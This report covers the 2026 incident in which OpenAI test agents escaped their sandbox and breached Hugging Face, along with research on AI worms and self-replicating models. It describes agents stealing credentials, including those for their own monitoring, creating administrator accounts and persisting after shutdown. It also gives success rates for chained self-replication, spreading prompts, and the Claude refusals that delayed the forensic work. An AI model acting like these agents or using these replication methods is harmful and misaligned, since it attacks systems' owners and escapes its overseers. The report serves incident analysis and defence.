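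From the first stolen credentials to the last action took 57 hours and 36 minutes. That was too slow to meet any of three possible goals:

- to protect the first credentials, Hugging Face would have had to act before the agents shared them 26 minutes later
- to keep the agents from gaining administrator rights over its clusters, it had about 18 hours
- to protect its source code, it had about 44 hours.

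An on-call engineer could probably have met the second and third deadlines if the system had paged one on Saturday morning, but almost no human response could have met the first.

The attack was also already shrinking when Hugging Face cut it off. Recorded actions fell from 320 an hour on Saturday to 162 on Sunday and 79 on Monday. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but could not establish why. If those runs had continued, Hugging Face might have found it harder to remove the agents on Monday.

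Accounts differ on how long the incident lasted. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) describes a four-day breach, which fits counting from 9 July, when the agents were still setting up their base elsewhere. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* dates containment to 16 July, but the recovered records end on 13 July.

### Reading the logs

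After cutting off an intruder, responders still need to find out what it took and which credentials to cancel. Checking 17,600 actions at one minute each would take one person about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Ten people could do it in four working days.

Hugging Face used its own AI agents to decode the attackers' encrypted data, put the attackers' actions in order, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. The decoding mattered most, because a simple text search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. If Hugging Face had relied on that search, it might have left many stolen credentials active.

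Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's models Claude Opus and Fable, which ran on outside servers, but they refused much of the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from being sent to outside servers.

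Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost because of the refusals. They probably delayed recovery more than containment, since staff can disconnect an intruder without a full history of its actions. A smaller company might have lost much more time, because it would have had to find hardware for a large model, and people who could run it, during the emergency.

Developers can check defenders' identities in advance. If they removed safeguards for anyone who claimed to be a defender, attackers could make the same claim. OpenAI has a programme that gives approved security teams wider access to its models, but it added Hugging Face only after the attack, according to OpenAI (2026). Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

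### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Neither side knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they had regained administrator rights over Artifactory on 13 July, and nobody noticed for six days.

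OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours the agents did most of their damage inside OpenAI:

| Time (UTC), 19 July | Time since the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring software |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | They take control of a machine outside their sandbox |
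| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | They create a new administrator account |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | One agent solves the task OpenAI had set it |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the runs |

Some of these agents ran on a different model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator rights. So stopping the first model would not have been enough unless OpenAI had also removed those keys and code.

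Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the credentials because someone had used them in the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

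If Hugging Face had traced the agents to OpenAI on 13 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests before the escalation on 19 July. A national response team could not have shortened the delay in connecting the two cases, because it would have needed reports from both companies, and OpenAI did not know it had an incident until 19 July.

OpenAI then had to find every running copy of the models. It reported that all workloads for the main model's family were shut down by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found one more version still running and shut it down. The search took ten days even though all the copies were on systems OpenAI controlled.

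### The longest delay

| Step | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: first detection | First note on the board, 12 May | A team sees board activity, about 26 May | About 2 weeks |
| OpenAI: first diagnosis and decision | A team sees board activity, about 26 May | Artifactory goes offline, 5 July | About 40 days |
| OpenAI: second detection | Agents regain internet access, 8 July | Alert, 19 July | 11½ days |
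| OpenAI: second diagnosis and decision | Alert, 12:03 on 19 July | Responders begin stopping runs, 17:37 | 5 h 34 min |
| OpenAI: containment | Responders begin stopping runs, 19 July | New runs blocked, 20 July; last model off, 29 July | About a day; 10 days |
| Hugging Face: detection to containment | First stolen credentials, 11 July | Agents' last action, 13 July | 57 h 36 min |
| Both: connecting the cases | Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | 20 July | 4 days |

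The longest delay was the 40 days between the first sighting at OpenAI and the shutdown of Artifactory. OpenAI acted because the service had broken down, not because of what its staff had seen. The 27 June alert came during this period, but better sensors would not have helped that day because responders already knew what the agents were doing.

After the restart, detection took the longest. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' chain of thought (the reasoning they write out as they work) for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on the ExploitGym tests. Anthropic was similarly slow to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

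All three of OpenAI's alerts came on a weekend, and most of the intrusion at Hugging Face also happened on a weekend. OpenAI's staff did respond on weekends, so weekend timing explains less of OpenAI's delay than of Hugging Face's.

Most of these dates depend on the companies' own accounts. Staff from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, but the company's response to the incident was outside the scope of their investigation, so they did not check who knew what and when. Readers criticised the limits on the investigation in comments on a forum post of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. OpenAI's account is credible on the main points because it is unflattering, and it also fits earlier reporting that the company had disputed. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* describes a Reuters report that OpenAI took about a week to discover what had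 happened. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them, and the dates it later published put the discovery a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

### How the companies and their critics read it

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" and calls the incident a warning shot. One of the outside investigators also calls it a warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and says it might be the last one.

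Hugging Face draws a more practical lesson in its timeline, which skybrian quotes at length in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The company says a capable human could have exploited the same weaknesses. But AI agents can try far more routes, so ordinary mistakes become more dangerous and defenders have to connect signals from different systems faster. Hugging Face did connect the signals in this attack, but it missed a page, which supports its point about speed.

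Forlini argues that if OpenAI really didn't know what its agents were doing, its ability to monitor them is in doubt. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under US computer crime law, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that got out. A reader replied that prosecutors proved intent in Morris's case and would find that harder here. Another difference is that Morris could not recall his worm, while OpenAI could have stopped its tests on any day after the first sighting in May.

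### What changed afterwards

Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. It rebuilt so much because the agents had scattered test code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, and rebuilding a doubtful machine was safer than trying to prove it clean. The company also changed its alert system so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. That change would probably have saved the most time in an attack like this one.

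The most severe alerts at OpenAI page staff at any hour, and OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, a test continued unless staff found a reason to stop it. If the new rule had been in force on 19 July, and the alert had paged someone at once, the tests would have stopped by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule would have helped on 27 June only if someone had classed the alert as severe.

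OpenAI now also requires chain-of-thought monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or reinforcement learning (training by reward). It estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly for days, but OpenAI made it after studying those agents. A model that wrote down less of its reasoning would be harder to catch this way.

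When OpenAI published its report on 26 August, it was still developing a tool to stop all tests of a given type across its systems. Its responders had no such tool in July. The company was also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page, and it said its eventual goal was fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

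## How fast self-spreading AI has moved so far

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have stopped them all at once. Other tests in 2026 involved AI that could keep spreading without its developer's computers. In one, a model broke into three servers in turn and installed a working copy of itself on each, in under three hours. On cheap household devices, a single installation would take days. Both are slow compared with the Slammer worm, which doubled the number of computers it had infected every 8.5 seconds.

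### Prompts, worms and weights

News reports use "self-replicating AI" for three different things: prompts that AI assistants pass to each other, AI worms, and models that copy their own weights.

A spreading prompt is a set of instructions, hidden in an email or chat message, that gets an AI assistant to copy them into messages to other assistants. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which a prompt spread this way between email assistants. *ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei et al., 2026) presents a self-replicating attack on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents with more than 40,000 active installations. A prompt fits into an ordinary message, so it could travel quickly, but it only affects assistants that read and obey it.

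The same program can be an AI worm, which breaks into machines, and self-replicate, which means installing a working model on another machine. Guan and colleagues built an AI worm at the University of Toronto. Fudan University in Shanghai, the AI safety group Palisade Research and Anthropic have tested whether agents can self-replicate.

| Experiment | What spread | Did the agent have to break in? | Did it install a model? |
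|---|---|---|---|
| ClawWorm | Instructions passed between AI agents | No | No |
| Toronto | The worm's own program | Yes | Only in a separate test |
| Fudan | A model | No, it already had access | Yes |
| Palisade | A model | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | A model | No, the researchers left the entrance open | Yes, but a much smaller one than the model in charge |

### The Toronto worm

The Toronto worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Guan and colleagues released it into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including office computers, servers and small connected devices. They let it run for seven days without human help and repeated the experiment 15 times.

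On average, the worm correctly identified the flaw in 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 (70 per cent of the network) and started a copy of its program on 20.4 (62 per cent). Guan and colleagues report that it exploited 73.8 per cent, counting only the machines whose flaw it had identified.

Only 44 per cent of the worm's attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. In two thirds of the failures, it found the right flaw and chose a suitable method but wrote faulty code. Repeated attempts made up for these failures, because when one copy failed on a machine, another could try later with a different plan.

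The worm took about five days to reach half the network, spreading to roughly three machines a day. Growth was close to linear at first, then slowed as the worm ran out of easy targets. Code Red and Slammer grew exponentially at first, but the Toronto worm's extra copies seem to have added little attacking power. This is probably because each attack needed hundreds of responses from the model, and all the copies shared a fixed pool of GPUs that the researchers also used for other runs.

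That shared pool makes the results hard to apply to a real outbreak. Guan and colleagues warn that it may overstate how fast the worm would spread for an attacker who starts with a single GPU. Later in an outbreak it could understate the speed, since every GPU a real worm captured would add to its capacity. In a separate test with physical GPUs, the worm installed the model and started a working copy in 69 per cent of 32 attempts.

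The network was also easy to attack. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, and no machine had antivirus or other active defences. Each machine could reach all the others, whereas many companies divide their networks into sections. The experiment therefore measured how well the worm attacked vulnerable machines, not how long it would take to find them among well-protected ones. However, Guan and colleagues deliberately left out any means for the worm to hide, which a criminal would probably add.

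The worm could also exploit flaws disclosed after its model was trained. The researchers added three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026 and let the worm look up the published information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61 per cent). An AI worm that is already spreading could therefore start using a new flaw soon after its disclosure, before most owners have installed the patch.

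Cleaning some of the infected machines would not have stopped the agent, because the remaining copies could find another GPU and attack the cleaned machines again. On several occasions the agent also changed its own code after an attempt failed, so the researchers placed all their containment measures outside the simulated machines, where it could not alter them.

### Early tests of self-replication

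Researchers first tested whether a model could install a copy of itself when nothing was set up to stop it. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that the Fudan team gave two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. In ten trials, Meta's model produced a working copy 50 per cent of the time and Alibaba's 90 per cent. The models solved practical problems such as missing files and conflicting programs. In one version of the test, the model also had to tell its copy to make further copies.

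*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Fudan team later achieved a 70 per cent success rate with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B. The agent again had direct access to the target machine. These tests showed that open-weight models could handle the installation, but did not test whether they could break in, as a worm must.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, which separately tests whether an AI model can obtain money and computing power, steal a model's weights, install that model elsewhere and keep it running. They concluded that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, though the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. On 15 of the 20 types of task, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least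 once in ten tries.

In all these tests, people told the model to replicate. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which found that models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025 but saw no model try to do so without being told to. They also cite a study in which more than half of the models did try without being told to when they had access to a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. An attacker can tell a model to replicate, so the speed of a deliberate attack depends only on the model's ability.

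### Palisade's chain of copies

In May 2026 Palisade published the first test that combined breaking into a server with installing a model on it. Air and colleagues gave an agent the address of a server running a vulnerable website. The agent had to find the flaw, obtain login details, take control of the server, and install a model and the software it needed. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

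| Attacking model | Model it copied | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6 per cent) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16 per cent) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81 per cent) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 |
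| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33 per cent) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19 per cent) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13 per cent) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33 per cent) |

The number after the hyphen in the Qwen names gives the model's size in billions of parameters.

The 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 is the rate at which it installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than itself, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private. The next attack would depend on the Qwen model, which succeeded in only 19 per cent of its own attempts. For Claude to spread copies of itself, someone would first have to steal its weights.

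These rates also leave out attempts in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 attempts and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. Refusals would do little to slow a determined attacker using an open-weight model, because the attacker can reword the request or retrain the model to comply.

Claude Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4 almost entirely in installing the model. Opus 4 took control of the server in all 36 attempts but got a copy running in only two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 and got a copy running in 29. Many of the Qwen models' failures also came after the break-in, for example because a transfer timed out or the agent had more text than it could process at once.

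Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could make further copies. Using Qwen3.5-122B, they saved a successful copy, aimed it at a new server with a different flaw, and then did the same with the copy it made. The success rate fell from 19 per cent in the first round to 9 per cent in the second and 6 per cent in the third. The targets differed, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean the copies were getting worse.

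For the final test, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, running on the first. The model broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself and started it. That copy attacked the third machine, and the next copy attacked the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

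This chain shows how fast such a model can spread when everything goes well. If each hop had a one in three chance of success, as in the model's first-round tests, only about 4 per cent of chains would complete three hops without a retry. An attacker could start many chains or let each copy try again, so a low success rate would slow the spread but not necessarily stop it.

The servers were also much easier targets than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, a suitable GPU, and login details stored where websites rarely keep them. The agent also knew where to find its target. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers that have a suitable GPU and accept connections from the internet.

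### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

Household devices are much easier to find and break into than GPU servers. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) examines whether an AI model could spread through household devices. Zhou and Freeman, who work for Anthropic, argue that such a worm could be hard to shut down but might need days to double in size.

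They bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each. One box had too little memory for Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, so they split the model across all 15. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 100-word paragraph would take more than four minutes.

Another test checked whether a small model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of nine types, including Apple computers and a PC with a gaming graphics card. At the speed of the TV boxes, the setup would take 28 to 51 hours for this model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger Gemma, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the small model's success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent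 when each copy left notes for the next.

The only complete replication needed a far larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face had used to read its logs. GLM-5.2 spread across all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials and reached seven in the other. It has 744 billion parameters, so it ran on a separate server and installed an 8-billion-parameter model on each device. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

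Zhou and Freeman had left a maintenance connection open on every device, with no password, so they treat the result as an upper bound. They write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). Centrum.cz notes that some cheap TV boxes leave the factory with this connection open, so the test was less artificial than it sounds.

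### What slows self-spreading AI

Most of the delay comes from running the model. Slammer did the same thing on every machine, whereas an AI worm has to examine each target, make a plan, read the results and often try something else. Gemma's estimated setup time on the TV boxes implies roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens of output. A server that produced 50 tokens per second would finish in 33 to 70 minutes. This excludes download time, but it is close to the 30 to 60 minutes per copy in Palisade's tests. The same work can therefore take an hour or most of a week, depending on the processor.

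The weights are also very large. Those of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, the size of roughly 300 million copies of Slammer. Transferring them at 100 megabits per second would alone take more than two and a half hours. In some of Palisade's tests, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face's public site instead, without being told to. The infected machine then doesn't have to send the weights, but the new victim still has to download the whole file.

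Few machines have a processor that can run a capable model at a useful speed. The Toronto worm partly avoided this problem because copies on ordinary machines sent their queries to copies on machines with a GPU. Only some infected machines need a GPU under this arrangement, but the more copies share one, the longer each waits. Small devices can share the work of running a model, as the TV boxes did, but the constant traffic between them slows it down. The 15 boxes were on one local network, and boxes in different homes would be slower still.

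Failed attempts add to these delays. If one attempt in three succeeds, an agent needs three attempts on average for each new copy. Failures also leave traces, such as rejected logins and crashed programs, which give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

### Which limits are easing

Reliability has improved fastest. Claude's success rate in Palisade's test rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months. Open-weight models also improved without getting bigger. Qwen3.5-35B took control of the server in 36 per cent of attempts and never produced a working copy. Its successor, which is the same size, took control in 81 per cent of attempts and produced a working copy in 13 per cent.

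Useful models are also getting smaller. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), published in October, describes a 30-billion-parameter model that can carry out long tasks on consumer hardware. If developers store each parameter in 4 bits, the weights of such a model take up about 15 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can transfer in 20 minutes. Its developers trained it using a much larger model, a method that gives small models some of the ability of the largest ones.

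*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) concludes that current models are so large that covert spread is easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Its experiments explore another way around the size problem, in which a model replicates by teaching a new model instead of copying its own weights. Most use very small models because training a new one in every generation is expensive.

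Zhou and Freeman project that models with up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2's current ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They add that small models that spread by copying their weights may be possible soon after. The projection relies on a general index of AI ability, which may be a poor guide to how well a model can replicate. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B did better than Qwen3.5-122B, which is more than four times its size. Long sequences of steps also remain difficult for very small models. Saxton gave a 1-billion-parameter model control of three household devices, and it reported switching on a garage light that did not exist.

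Suitable processors are becoming more common, but more slowly, because people have to buy new equipment. Air and colleagues expect the number of servers with GPUs to grow. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that some new security cameras and video-conferencing systems have chips designed for small AI models.

The Toronto, Palisade and Anthropic experiments all left out active defences, so it is less clear whether security measures would stop these systems. A well-run network might block most attempts at the first step. But defences vary between owners, and a worm can spread among the networks with the weakest ones.

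### Attacks outside the laboratory

In most of the AI-assisted attacks that security agencies had reported by early December 2026, people used AI as a tool. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which the company's Claude model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People still made four to six important decisions in each operation. The attackers also depended on Anthropic's computers to run the model, so the company could cut them off.

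In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, organisations in several sectors had reported attacks since September. The attackers combined software designed to test a company's defences with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some services went offline, and in other cases the attackers got into the organisations' systems.

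None of the flaws the attacks exploited was new. The software tried weak passwords and looked for systems owners had left open to the internet, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. But the NCSC warned that AI can find a weakness in minutes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks have also become cheaper and more persistent. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation gave a similar warning about the speed of the attacks.

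The NCSC's annual statistics end on 31 August, so they do not include the autumn increase. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* says the centre received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to that date and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of which were nationally significant. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find on a much larger scale.

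Like the Toronto worm, the attacks in the NCSC's November report used cheap open-weight models to help find and exploit ordinary weaknesses. But people chose the targets and kept the software running. News accounts of the report don't mention any program that installed a model on its victims' machines and spread from there. As of October, Anthropic's researchers had not seen a public demonstration of self-replication between real household devices.

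### The sceptics' case

Many security practitioners think self-spreading models distract from the people who already use AI to attack. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, found Anthropic's results unsurprising. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), he calls human attackers using AI the biggest current threat. A specialist quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* agrees and argues that the most powerful models need too much computing power to spread this way. The NCSC's findings support this view for 2026.

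Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity expert, doubts that Palisade's agents would get far in a real company. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compares the test targets to "soft jelly" and says even moderate monitoring could make the results much less frightening. He also says that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network after every break-in would be very noticeable. As of May, he knew of nobody who had done this outside a laboratory.

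Large transfers would help defenders notice an attack, but only if someone acts on them in time. Hugging Face's systems detected the July intrusion but did not page anyone. Transfers of this size are also routine at companies that work with AI. The Toronto worm's design needs the large file only on machines with a GPU, so infecting other machines would not involve a large transfer.

Tom's Hardware questions whether an attacker would gain much from Anthropic's scenario. Zhou and Freeman imagined a worm as large as Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices. If every 15 devices shared a model, the network could run about 133,000 copies, but their combined output would equal that of only about 40 H100 data-centre GPUs. That is a good reason not to expect criminals to build such a worm for its computing power. Tom's Hardware also calculates that setting up all those devices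 would take a single agent about 6,300 years. This figure is less reassuring, because thousands of copies would share the work. A worm could also do damage without producing much text, because it would already control the devices.

O'Reilly's argument is strongest for company networks where staff investigate unusual traffic. Few people monitor the traffic from a TV box at home. Its owner might notice a slow internet connection, but would probably not suspect the box.

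## Estimating the response window for self-spreading AI

A self-spreading AI that kept up the fastest pace measured so far would reach a thousand machines in about nine hours. It would take most of a day if a more realistic share of its attempts failed, and almost a year at the pace of the Toronto worm. These figures come from simple arithmetic on laboratory results and have not been tested against a real outbreak. They depend more on the assumptions than on the measurements.

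### Exponential and linear growth

A threat grows exponentially if every copy keeps making more copies at the same pace. With a doubling time *T*, it goes from one copy to *N* copies in

*T × log₂ N*

and a delay of *D* multiplies the number of copies by

*2^(D/T)*

The term log₂ *N* is the number of doublings, which is about 10 for a thousand copies and 20 for a million.

Growth is linear if extra copies add no attacking power. In that case, a threat that gains *g* machines a day gains *g × D* machines during a delay of *D* days, however large it already is.

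The Toronto worm behaved roughly like this. It gained one machine about every 8 hours, so a day's delay would cost about three.

In the chain of copies that Air and colleagues tested at Palisade, each hop took about 54 minutes. If every copy kept attacking and always succeeded, the number of copies would double every 54 minutes. But the same model succeeded in only 33 per cent of its separate first-round tests. If a share *p* of attempts succeeds and failures take as long as successes, each 54-minute round multiplies the number of copies by 1 + *p*. The time to reach *N* copies is then

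*54 minutes × ln N / ln(1 + p)*

The table also includes a 6 per cent success rate, which a larger model achieved on its third hop, and a case based on Anthropic's cheap TV boxes. Tom's Hardware puts the time to set up the larger model on those boxes at 71 to 150 hours, which the table uses as the doubling time.

| Case | Time to 1,000 copies | Time to 1 million copies | Effect of a day's delay |
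|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 8.5 seconds, like Slammer | 85 seconds | 3 minutes | The outbreak is over |
| Palisade's pace, every attempt succeeds | 9 hours | 18 hours | Over 100 million times as many copies |
| Palisade's pace, 33 per cent succeed | 22 hours | 43 hours | About 2,000 times as many |
| Palisade's pace, 6 per cent succeed | 4½ days | 9 days | About five times as many |
| TV boxes | 1 to 2 months | 2 to 4 months | 12 to 26 per cent more |
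| Toronto worm's pace, linear growth | 11 months | Over 900 years | Three more machines |

The TV box figures leave out the time needed to find and break into each device. Anthropic's researchers called their estimate of the spread rough because it relied on one type of gadget and one past botnet, according to the Daily Dispatch's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026).

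An AI worm that carries its model with it can't spread as fast as Slammer. But Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid in which ordinary code does the routine work and calls an AI model only when something unexpected happens. If a model found a widespread flaw and ordinary code then exploited it everywhere, responders would have only minutes. The slowness of language models therefore gives defenders more time only if the worm needs a model for every new victim.

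### Which assumptions matter most

The estimates for Palisade's pace assume that suitable targets never run out, that failed attempts take as long as successful ones, and that nobody tries to stop the spread. The most important assumption is that every copy keeps attacking.

In Palisade's chain, each copy attacked only the next server. If only the newest copy ever attacks, the worm gains one machine every 54 minutes and takes 37 days to reach a thousand instead of nine hours. The Toronto result is just as sensitive to how many copies attack. If every copy of that worm could take over a new machine every 8 hours, it would reach a thousand in about three and a half days instead of 11 months.

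Either change alters the window by a factor of about 100. A real worm's kind of growth would depend on whether it gains computing power as it spreads. The main experiment by Guan and colleagues could not show which kind to expect, because all copies shared a fixed pool of GPUs.

The response window also depends on how quickly copies can find targets. If a copy needed a day to find each vulnerable GPU server, the time to reach a thousand copies at a 33 per cent success rate would rise from 22 hours to 25 days.

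An outbreak can also slow because it runs out of targets. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked an attack that spreads between the memories of AI agents. At first, each infected agent infected more than one other on average, but that number fell below one as clean agents became scarce, so total infections grew roughly linearly. Among agents infected by the thirtieth time step, 43 per cent infected no others, while the top fifth caused 62 per cent of further infections. If servers differ as much in how many others they infect, cutting off a few well-connected ones early could slow an outbreak considerably.

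The duration of a failed attempt matters much less. If failures took half as long as successes, the 22-hour window would shrink to about 16 hours.

Defenders would lengthen the window, though nobody knows by how much. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, says real company networks are harder to spread through than a laboratory because they have inconsistent settings and old systems. Canale's simulated company, where people contained 32 of 73 attacks, gives a rough idea of the effect. If defenders everywhere stopped the same share before the new copy was running, the window would grow from 22 hours to 36. The worm would still spread, because a copy that failed on one server could try another.

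### How much time is left after the first alarm

Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes a model needs to copy itself with the 10 days that companies typically take to detect an intruder. But the 10-day figure applies to a single victim, and a spreading AI has more victims every hour.

Suppose half of all victims would notice the intrusion within a time *M*, and that their chances of noticing are independent and constant. Somebody has then noticed, with even odds, once the victims' combined time under attack adds up to *M*. If the number of copies grows exponentially at a rate *r*, this happens when it reaches

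*1 + rM*

At a 33 per cent success rate, *r* is about 0.32 per hour. Mandiant's latest median is 14 days, so *M* is 336 hours. The first alarm would therefore come after about 15 hours, when there are around 110 copies.

| Share of attempts that succeed | First alarm | Copies by then | Time left before 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 7 hours | 260 | Under 2 hours |
| 33 per cent | 15 hours | 110 | 7 hours |
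| 6 per cent | 2 days | 23 | 2½ days |

Some past responses would have met a seven-hour deadline. In July 2026, OpenAI began stopping its tests five and a half hours after the alert. Marcus Hutchins triggered WannaCry's kill switch about an hour and a half after he started to investigate. Berkeley's programmers would have been slightly late, since their first fix for the Morris worm came about eight hours after staff at MIT noticed it. Hugging Face would have been much too late, as nearly 58 hours passed between the first stolen credentials and the agents' last action.

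These comparisons favour the responders, because OpenAI controlled every computer its models ran on and Hutchins needed nobody's permission to register a web address. Stopping a worm on thousands of servers with different owners would require those owners to cooperate, and the Conficker group took twelve weeks to organise that. At Palisade's pace, a response that slow would fail even if only 6 per cent of the worm's attempts to copy itself succeeded.

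One alarm may also not be enough. Several organisations saw signs of the SolarWinds intrusion months before anyone understood it. At a 33 per cent success rate, about 1,500 copies of the AI would already exist if nobody connected the alarms until the tenth.

### Removing copies faster than they spread

Meeting the deadline does not end an outbreak if some copies survive. Once containment begins, responders also have to remove copies faster than new ones appear. On average, they must find and remove each copy before it has had time to make another:

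- within 54 minutes if every attempt succeeds
- within 2.7 hours if 33 per cent succeed
- within 15 hours if 6 per cent succeed
- within three to six days on the TV boxes.

A typical dwell time of 14 days fails all four tests. To pass them, responders would have to search for copies as soon as they knew what to look for, instead of waiting for each victim to notice one.

The cleanup work also grows with the outbreak. At a 33 per cent success rate, a thousand copies make about 370 more in the next hour. A team that can clean 50 machines an hour can shrink the outbreak only while there are fewer than about 135 copies. If the outbreak grew linearly at the Toronto worm's pace, cleaning four machines a day would be enough at any size, provided the cleaned machines stayed clean.

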